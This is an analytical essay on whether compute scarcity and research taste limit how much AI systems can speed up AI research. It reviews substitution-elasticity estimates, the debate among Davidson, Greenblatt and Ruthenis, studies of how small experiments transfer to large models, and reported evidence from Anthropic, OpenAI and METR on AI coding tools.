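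The study assumed that labs spend a third as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024. The estimates probably differ partly because the reported training costs included many experimental runs.

Using the wrong ratio doesn't bias the estimates if it is wrong by the same factor every year, because each lab's constant absorbs the error. But the estimates will be off if the true ratio changed over time. If labs could run fewer near-frontier experiments in 2024 than in 2014, the two estimates should be closer together. In the example above, if the lab's research compute per employee had risen fourfold instead of eightfold, the raw-compute elasticity would be 2 instead of 3. The lab would be running half as many near-frontier experiments per employee at four times the price,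 which implies an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.

The staff and pay figures have problems too. The headcounts include product and operations staff, which biases the raw-compute estimate unless researchers' share of the total stayed constant. If that share fell as the labs began selling products, compute per researcher rose faster than measured, and the estimate is too low. For wages, Whitfill and Wu had financial statements from DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and from OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. They filled most of the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If stock made up a growing share of pay, labour costs rose faster than they estimated, and the raw-compute estimate is too high.

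They repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether these problems mattered.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict labs' pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The DeepMind figures suggest that guesses about wages didn't drive the results. Another possible problem is that labs may pay more because their researchers have more chips to work with, which would make pay partly a result of the compute-to-labour ratio. The last row avoids this by using wages for skilled workers in the surrounding area, and the results change little.

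The estimate with different compute prices is 0.89, which is more troubling because an elasticity below 1 would make labour and compute complements, though Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar to the others. With γ at one half, it implies a ceiling of a little over 300 times today's research effort. Its standard error is 0.10, so an elasticity of 1 is also consistent with the data.

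All these estimates also assume that labs can buy the mix of people and chips they want. A lab that can't find enough engineers, or has to order chips years ahead, will end up with a different mix for reasons unrelated to how well one replaces the other.

### Whether there is a hard limit

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, the debate relied on figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He calculated that if AI research were like manufacturing, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today. He thought any limit below ten times today's pace was implausible.

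He gives three reasons why the manufacturing figures may not apply to an intelligence explosion. The figures come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They mostly measure effects within a year or so, and firms that have longer to reorganise can make better use of extra workers. They also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or cleverer ones.

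Davidson's other arguments are about AI research itself. Labs need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A lab could also run smaller trials, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early, while a washing machine factory has few similar options. Progress may also need only one approach that uses little compute, since researchers can switch to whichever approach makes the best use of plentiful labour. Davidson concluded that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He thought the exact value within that range would matter little at first and a great deal once labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But when labour has grown 10,000-fold, the formula's results for the two ends of the range already differ more than sixfold.

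One objection is that experiments that use less compute don't help if progress depends on how many experiments can be run near the size of the largest models. Davidson answered that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, and that progress in algorithms should have slowed if such experiments were the constraint. This is a reasonable point, but many more researchers joined the field over the same decade and may have made up for the loss. Davidson's claim is also about the world's total supply of chips, and a single lab may have kept up its number of large experiments by spending more.

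Greenblatt objected that the formula gives absurd results when used this way. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical lab employee. Someone there could use the formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob does alone, yet today's labs already go much faster than that. Likewise, in a world with today's researchers and a single abacus, the formula would imply that modern chips hardly help.

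The mistake in both cases is to set γ at one half. Bob can't use the chips he already has, so extra chips would be nearly worthless to him and γ should be close to 0. The ceiling depends on what limits research now as well as on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling is 243 times today's effort if γ is one third, 32 times if γ is one half, and less than 8 times if γ is two thirds. So Davidson's ceiling of 32 depends heavily on his assumption that labour and compute matter equally today.

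He defended that assumption by pointing out that labs pay a lot for researchers and that researchers ask for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless. The labs' more recent hiring and chip purchases support him. But this evidence only rules out extreme values of γ, and changing γ from one third to two thirds changes the ceiling thirtyfold.

Greenblatt also argued against a low elasticity by pointing out that compute has grown much more than the number of researchers since AlexNet. If the two were poor substitutes, there should by now be too few researchers for more chips to help much. Labs should also have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share has grown. Davidson found this convincing against the simple formula with raw compute, but weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because labs have to spend more just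 to keep running the same number of those. Greenblatt's argument therefore has the same problem as Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

### Newer estimates

Newer evidence on γ comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of labs' research spending, with a central figure of 67%. If labs balance their spending well, γ is about two thirds. Ten times the labour would then raise research effort 2.2-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 1.9-fold if it is 0.83.

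That is close to the doubling that Ruthenis allowed for, though he reached it differently. The calculation covers all research labour, including deciding what to try, so a tenfold increase in engineering alone would probably add less. But it treats AI engineers as extra staff, and faster engineers are worth more than additional ones. It also relies on labs being free to balance their spending, which is doubtful because chips and skilled people are in short supply.

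Experiments would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Labs would have to run some of these experiments themselves, because few others have enough chips for the largest training runs.

One small experiment has measured something close to this trade-off. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on research tasks with different amounts of thinking. While an experiment was running, one version had to keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting, but its total cost was 53%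 higher.

The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency multiplier runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all. If the central estimate of 1.38 is right, and that gain is worth as much as 38% more chips, buying the chips would have been cheaper. Extra thinking would still make sense for a lab that couldn't get more chips.

### How engineers save chip time

If a team has 1,000 chip-days a week for experiments and each trial takes 10, it can run 100 trials a week. If bugs and crashes ruin a fifth of them, the team gets 80 usable results.

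First, an engineer rewrites the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, and each trial now takes 8 chip-days. Next, the team starts checking its code before each launch, which halves the number of failed runs. Finally, the team notices that half of its trials are clearly going badly a quarter of the way through and starts stopping those early, so the average trial now takes 5 chip-days.

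| Improvement | Chip-days per trial | Trials per week | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Faster kernels | 8 | 125 | 100 |
| Half as many failed runs | 8 | 125 | 112 |
| Stopping bad trials early | 5 | 200 | 180 |

No single change doubled the output, but together they more than doubled it because their gains multiplied. The numbers are invented, and a team that already does all this would gain much less. Still, the example shows how a lab can be short of both chips and engineers at once.

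Better experimental design can save more compute. A team testing two changes to a model can run all four combinations: neither change, each on its own, and both. Every run then gives information about both changes, and the team also learns whether they clash. This takes some planning but no more compute than two separate comparisons.

Most of these savings eventually run out. Preventing failed runs can save only the compute that those runs would have wasted. A kernel that already gets half of the chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Stopping trials early risks discarding a method that starts slowly but would have performed best in the end.

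Learning from smaller trials has no such obvious limit. If researchers could predict a large model's behaviour from trials a thousandth of its size instead of a hundredth, they could run ten times as many with the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, x would be ten times as high. Engineers can help by making small and large runs as alike as possible, but knowing which small results to trust takes research taste.

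Better methods have saved an enormous amount of compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the labs used a lot of compute to find those methods, so the figure doesn't show what engineers could have achieved with a fixed supply of chips.

### Why a 52-fold speed-up doesn't carry over

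Anthropic has tested how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

A lab that could make its real training runs 52 times as fast would need less than 2% of the chips. Where we have figures, the savings from AI have been much smaller. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Today's models are much better than they were in 2025, when AlphaEvolve came out, but most of the difference between its 1% saving and the 52-fold speedup probably comes from the code each started with.

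The human result on Anthropic's test reflects how much room for improvement the test code had. If a skilled engineer could make a lab's main training code four times as fast in a day, the lab would save billions of dollars, and someone would have done it long ago. Code that hundreds of engineers have already tuned has few such gains left. If it runs at half of the hardware's maximum speed, even a perfect engineer can only double its speed.

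A large training run also spends time on many steps, such as arithmetic, moving data between chips and recovering from failures. Speeding up one step helps only in proportion to its share of the total time. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the total and an AI makes it 25% faster, the whole run takes 1% less time. To save much more, the AI has to speed up other steps too, and it may be bad at improving some of them.

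Small tests give quick, clear results. An AI can change code, time it and try again within minutes. In a large training run, a change may cause problems only when thousands of chips work together, or may slightly damage the model in a way that shows up weeks later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with changes to a model's basic design. They also report that AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

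The rise from 3 to 52 is therefore much better evidence about Claude's skill than about how many chips Anthropic can save. It still matters for new research code, which people usually write quickly and run only a few times. Much of that code is probably far from its maximum speed because nobody thought optimizing it was worth a day of an engineer's time, and AI greatly reduces the time required. Because most research compute goes to experiments rather than final runs, speeding up experimental code could be worth more than saving another 1% on the final run. The size of the gains depends on how much experimental code is slow, and labs don't publish that.

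### Labs with fewer chips

Some labs already have much less compute than OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If engineering could easily replace compute, labs like these should be able to keep up by hiring talented people.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab replacing compute with engineering work. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek's researchers also developed new methods, including a more efficient form of attention. Having few chips may have pushed them to take risks on methods that save compute, while a lab with more chips can keep using the methods it knows.

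But R1 came out after o1, so DeepSeek already knew that this kind of reasoning model was possible. Epoch AI notes that most of the cost of developing a model goes on exploration, so a competitor that learns what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. The comparison also covers only training compute, which leaves out DeepSeek's own experiments.

Labs with few chips can also train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is often called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for them to keep up and guesses that it could cut the compute they need severalfold. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with Claude. To the extent that they did, they benefited from Anthropic's compute, so their success is weaker evidence of how far engineers can replace chips.

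Epoch AI concludes that labs with less compute, such as DeepSeek, can narrow a tenfold compute gap but probably can't close it. They have no obvious advantage in talent, since richer labs pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most important advances, including transformer-based language models, came from companies with plenty of chips. The richer labs can also copy whatever the others publish.

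This is some evidence against the idea that labour easily replaces compute, but it doesn't show a hard limit. Even with an elasticity of 1, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips would need ten times the labour to match it if γ is one half, and a hundred times if γ is two thirds. No company could hire that many good researchers and engineers, so a lab with few chips would fall behind in either case. AI engineers could supply that much labour, but they need chips to run on, so the labs with the most chips could run the most of them.

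## Research taste

A lab with plenty of chips and engineers can still waste them on experiments that were never going to work. Ruthenis named research taste, along with compute, as a main limit on AI research, and he didn't expect AI short of AGI to acquire it.

### Taste, ideas and authority

Ruthenis's four kinds of research labour help to separate taste from other skills. The table applies them to the sparse-attention project.

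| Kind of work | Example | Where taste comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Routine code | Writing scripts that launch the runs and record the scores | Hardly at all |
| Systems design | Making sparse attention fast on thousands of chips | Deciding which of several designs is worth building |
| New ideas | Suggesting that the model could skip most comparisons | Deciding which suggestions are worth a test |
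| Choice of direction | Building the next flagship model around sparse attention | Deciding whether the test results justify the risk |

Someone can be a superb engineer with poor research taste, or have many ideas but little sense of which to test. Choosing a research direction also takes authority. Ruthenis defined senior researchers as the people with the power to make a company's strategic research decisions, but power and good judgement don't always go together. A junior researcher may be right about sparse attention and have no say over the next model. An AI with excellent taste would also have no say until managers trusted it with compute.

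*TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). A team needs strategic taste to decide that reducing the compute used by attention is worth a year of its time, and tactical taste to decide whether a bad score calls for another run or a search for bugs. The people Greenblatt had talked to thought taste was fairly common, while Ruthenis thought it was scarce. Both views could be right if they were about different kinds of taste.

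Taste probably comes mostly from experience. Researchers see many experiments succeed or fail, or hear about them from colleagues, and form rules of thumb about what is worth trying. These rules go out of date as models get bigger and methods change, so researchers need new experiments to keep their taste current. If taste does depend on experience in this way, a lab with more chips develops it faster, and a brilliant newcomer can't make up for missing experience just by thinking longer.

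### Taste as a multiplier on compute

Suppose a lab has C chip-days for experiments, each experiment costs c chip-days, and a share p of them leads to something useful. The number of useful results is then

(C / c) × p

If each experiment uses 10 chip-days and p is 5%, the lab gets five useful results from 1,000 chip-days. Researchers with better taste who raised p to 10% would get ten, as many as the lab would get by buying another 1,000 chip-days with p still at 5%.

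How much a higher p would help depends on how much extra compute would help. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a guess by Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, that the company's Gemini programme would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times the compute. If each doubling of compute speeds up the programme by the same factor, one doubling would make it about 1.6 times as fast, and so would doubling p.

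But an engineer who halves c also doubles the number of useful results, so the formula gives no reason to think that taste matters more than engineering. If taste does matter more, it must be because a lab can't easily get more of it, or because p has more room to improve than c. A lab that starts with p at 5% could in principle improve it twentyfold, but nobody knows how much of that improvement is achievable when experiments have uncertain outcomes.

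The formula also counts every useful result equally. One discovery like the transformer is worth more than many small improvements, so a researcher who is rarely right could still have the best taste in the lab.

### Whether a worse AI researcher should get any chips

Inference Magazine argues that a lab should give no chips to an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. The AI needs chip time both to think and to test its ideas, and the lab could use that time for the best humans' next experiments instead. If the AI's ideas are 90% as good, the lab will never use them. Once some of them are 105% as good, researchers should notice and start using them.

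This would be right if the best researchers never ran out of equally good ideas, but their hundredth idea is usually worse than their first. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments, and the chance of success falls by the same percentage from each human idea to the next, from 20% for the best to 2% for the hundredth. Testing only these would give about eight successes on average. Now suppose an AI has 100 different ideas, each 90% as good as the human idea of the same rank. Although these are worse at every rank, the lab does best by running the AI's top 48 ideas and the humans' top 52, which gives about eleven successes.

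This example assumes that the AI's ideas differ from the humans' and that the lab can tell which are the most promising. If the AI mostly proposes ideas the researchers already had, or nobody can pick out its best ones, its share could fall to almost nothing. Inference Magazine says it will be hard to tell when a model's ideas have become better than a researcher's, so it expects a gradual handover.

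By the same reasoning, a lab should give all its chips to its single best researcher. Inference Magazine partly agrees, suggesting that labs might concentrate compute behind a few very talented scientists, with most other staff making them more efficient. But those scientists have limited time, and most decisions in a project are too small to bring to them. An AI with mediocre taste can stop a hopeless run overnight, when nobody else would. Greenblatt similarly told Ruthenis that an AI that was merely "ok" at directing experiments would still save a lot of human intervention.

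The argument is more convincing for the largest experiments, because a lab that can run only 24 of them a year can base every one on its best people's best ideas.

### What small experiments reveal about large ones

Ruthenis's case for taste relied partly on the claim that tricks that work in small models often fail in large ones, and vice versa. If small experiments reliably predicted results in large models, a lab could test almost everything with little compute and would need less taste.

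Another participant in the thread thought the claim was mostly false. He pointed to studies that tested old methods at today's scale and new methods at earlier, smaller scales, and understood them to show fairly consistently that the new methods work better at both. Ruthenis replied with a more careful version of the claim, in which a trick may improve a small model only by fixing a weakness that large models don't have. Another trick may do almost nothing at first and become very valuable later. For example, training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers can't get started if the model almost never finds one. He guessed that newer methods do work better at every scale, but by a smaller margin at small scales, where it is harder to tell great ideas from good ones.

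In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. They trained models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. By contrast, the transformer improvements they tested from 2017 to 2023 helped about equally at every size.

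So a small test would have correctly favoured the transformer but greatly understated its importance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation covers a range thousands of times larger than the experiments, so the factor of 350 could be far off. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the key difference in scaling by 25% either way. They did not run experiments on training data, which may matter just as much.

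There is weaker evidence for methods that look bad in small models and good in larger ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. The methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. This trend fits Ruthenis's view, but these methods did not beat the baseline at either size.

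A more recent study suggests that, for ordinary changes to the transformer, smaller tests are more useful for ruling out ideas than for choosing a successful one. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 published changes with a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two clearly helped after correction for the number of comparisons, and one of the two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

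Zhao and colleagues completed 3-billion-parameter runs for seven changes that had looked promising and two that had done badly. All nine had effects in the same direction as at the smaller size. But the ranking of the seven promising changes at the smaller size did not predict their ranking at the larger size (rank correlation −0.27). The differences between them were small, so chance could explain much of the reordering. All the changes also used the same training settings, which may not have suited some of them.

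Choosing what to measure takes judgement too. In the same study, replacing the usual attention calculation with one based on the sigmoid function raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4%, but lowered its average accuracy on twelve benchmarks by 16 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at prediction error, as many do to save time, would have thought the change almost harmless.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They blame much of the unreliability of small tests on poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the size of each update to the model. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the settings they tried came close to the best possible result, compared with 28% at 134 million. When they tried only 16 combinations of settings at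 each size, they couldn't reliably see how performance improved with scale. With 256, they could predict the performance of a model about eight times as large as any they had used for the prediction.

This much tuning is practical because small models take so little compute to train. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 models with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used their approach to decide where in a transformer to put the layers that rescale its internal values, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the standard answer using only as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

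They already knew that answer, though, and they still had to judge which extrapolation of the data to trust, because one way of extrapolating favoured the other design at larger sizes. Their method also doesn't work for research on training data, because models trained on different data can have the same prediction error but different abilities.

If careful tuning makes small experiments more reliable, more engineering can partly make up for scarce research taste. Few researchers have the patience to set up hundreds of careful runs for every idea, but AI agents could do it, and the lab would then need less intuition to judge which small results to believe.

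Some developers already test each change at several model sizes to see whether its benefit grows or shrinks. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a series of such tests, called a "wind tunnel", that the developers of the Ling models run before training a model with a trillion parameters. They report that they can forecast the final prediction error to within 0.01. *ArchSpace* (2026) recommends a similar series and notes that the smaller runs add little to the total compute, because the largest runs use most of it. The lab still has to choose which ideas get the largest runs.

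### Combining improvements

Ruthenis also argued that a trick has to both work at scale and fit with everything else in the lab's training system. He thought only senior researchers know the whole system well enough to make it fit.

Even compatible changes can help less together than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the individual changes they had tested and got a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. Zhao and colleagues saw hints of this too. Two changes to attention raised average accuracy by 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points on their own but by only 0.2 together, although repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.2 points. Another combination looked unremarkable at 1.2 billion parameters but ranked first at 3 billion.

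A lab with 20 promising changes has 190 pairs and over a thousand groups of three. It can't test every combination at a large scale, so researchers have to guess which changes will work together. Good guesses depend on understanding why each change helps.

But much of the work of combining changes is ordinary engineering. Someone has to find where two pieces of code rely on conflicting assumptions, rewrite one of them and check that nothing else broke. An AI agent that can read the whole codebase has an advantage over a new employee, but not over people who remember why the code was written that way. Even if Ruthenis is right that senior staff have to decide which changes to combine, they may not have to do most of the combining themselves.

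### Attempts to measure taste

Forecasters need a number for taste but have little to base it on. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), automating coding makes a lab faster at implementing experiments, while automating taste gives it more value from each one. In the model, the best human researchers, those at the 99.9th percentile, get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The model assumes that each further step up in taste multiplies this value by the same factor. One of its milestones is an AI that is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median. If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, such an AI would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher (3.7 cubed), before applying the model's upper limit on taste.

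The evidence for assuming a constant factor includes a survey of just 12 people, and AI Futures Project says many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses. The model also averages taste across the staff, which probably understates the influence of the few people who set the direction for everyone else.

These guesses strongly affect the model's predictions. In its fastest scenarios, AI improves its own taste so quickly that each doubling of its capabilities takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. This requires taste to improve faster than good ideas get harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids having to model taste separately by treating it and software engineering as a single skill. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, therefore doesn't use the model to predict how fast progress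 would be after automation.

Anthropic has tested its models' judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from research sessions between January and March 2026 in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026.

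Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Suppose researchers go wrong in 10 out of 100 decisions, and the model would do better in 6 of those 10. If it would do worse in 10% of the other 90, following it every time would improve 6 decisions and worsen 9. To know whether the model should make the decisions, Anthropic would also have to test it on moments when the researcher chose well.

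The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because both models were tested on the same moments. It is only about 17 more wins out of 129, so some of it could be luck. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred suggestions that resembled its own. Still, a model that often suggests a better next step could be useful as a second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

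In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents did everything except choose the problem and the scoring method. The project tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

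The agents designed all of their own experiments, which takes tactical taste. But if the two people worked normal weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, and with a clear score it is possible to succeed by trying many things. Anthropic also reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' method worked in the test, and they had no way of seeing that it would work less well at that scale.

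### A lasting limit or a learnable skill

In January 2025, Ruthenis thought models had made roughly no progress in judgement from GPT-3 to o1. He also said an AI that could reliably pick the best ideas would be AGI and could replace all human thinking. This makes it hard to refute his claim that AI short of AGI will lack taste, because he would count any AI that had taste as AGI.

His claim about the lack of progress is easier to check, and it no longer looks right. Anthropic's models have improved at choosing the next step, and Chan and colleagues reported that AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. The evidence from 2026 better fits Greenblatt's expectation, in the same thread, that AI would be very fast at engineering and passable at directing experiments.

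Anthropic suggests that taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It admits that more compute and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, but considers this unlikely. Inference Magazine thinks taste could be one of the last research skills AI masters, but expects AI to surpass the best human researchers eventually, and perhaps soon.

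Anthropic also argues that AI could speed up research a lot even if it never develops good taste, because breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If progress depends that much on rare changes, recognising the next one early could matter more than years of faster incremental work. Their estimate stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and most improvements in data, so incremental work may account for a larger share of recent progress.

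Models will probably acquire tactical taste before strategic taste, because they can get much more practice at it. A lab can train a model on its records of thousands of experiments, which show what a researcher tried next and whether it helped. Strategic decisions are rare, their results may take years to appear, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the lab had chosen differently.

The same lack of feedback makes it hard to know how good senior researchers are. If 1,000 people each made five big bets with even odds, about 31 would get all five right by luck. Some of the people whose taste a lab values most may just have been lucky. An AI with better strategic taste than theirs would need years to prove it.

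## What AI coding tools have changed inside the labs

The value of extra engineering is easier to judge than the value of taste, because AI coding tools have let the labs add engineering capacity and see what happens. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude had written only a few percent of the code the company merged. Fifteen months later, it wrote more than 80%. If a shortage of engineering time had been holding research back, progress should have sped up.

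This is only a rough test, because no similar lab went without the tools, the labs quickly added chips and staff over the same period, and by 2026 the agents were doing some research as well as engineering.

### What each side would have predicted

Ruthenis would have expected the labs to write far more code without progressing much faster. If they progressed twice as fast, that would still fit his overall estimate for AI short of AGI, but it would count against his hiring argument if the speedup came mostly from easier engineering.

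Greenblatt expected research labour to rise a lot and the pace of progress to rise less. His near-term forecasts were cautious. He expected research engineering to be only about twice as fast by early 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors.) A gain that small would be hard to tell from no gain, and it would have been consistent with both men's views.

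### Engineering output at Anthropic

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Mint reported a 45-fold increase for the third quarter, which suggests that the rise continued, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code.

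Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The 80% share is probably too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code. Some of the remaining 20% also comes from other software that generates code automatically. Taken literally, the two figures mean that code not credited to Claude could have grown by up to 60% per engineer since 2024 (a fifth of eight is 1.6). Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they used to, so much of that code is probably Claude's or machine-generated too.

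In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only the sort of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

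In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, which it found provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Staff also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had never assigned anyone to spend four years on it, so it presumably valued the fixes at less than that much of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of extra engineering would exaggerate the gain.

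In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work AI does without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

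By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. The ratings measure how staff and Claude divide the work, but not how much faster it gets done, because a task that Claude leads could take its supervisor five minutes or most of a day.

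### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this claim on its own measurements.

AI agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers now use agents for much more than code, including monitoring runs and solving technical problems, but high-level planning is still a tiny share of what the agents write.

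OpenAI also reports that each researcher who ran experiments ran more of them in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. Agent use rose over the same period, but the company's compute also grew a lot, and its figures don't separate the two effects.

Researchers now ask their colleagues for less help, which is a clearer sign of what the agents do. Posts in one of the main technical support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Newman had worried in January 2025 that junior staff take up more of their managers' time than they save. Agents seem to have saved some of that time, at least for this sort of troubleshooting.

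OpenAI also provided evidence about chips when it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons in August. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but work on other models then expanded enough to offset about 85% of that drop. The researchers evidently had other experiments they could run at short notice, as one would expect if they had more experiments to run than chips to run them on.

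### METR's trials with developers

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

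Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The tools used in this study are now outdated, and the result doesn't cover agents that can work for hours. The developers also knew their projects so well that an AI had less to add. The gap between what they believed and what happened is still relevant, because so much of the evidence from the labs consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

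METR repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

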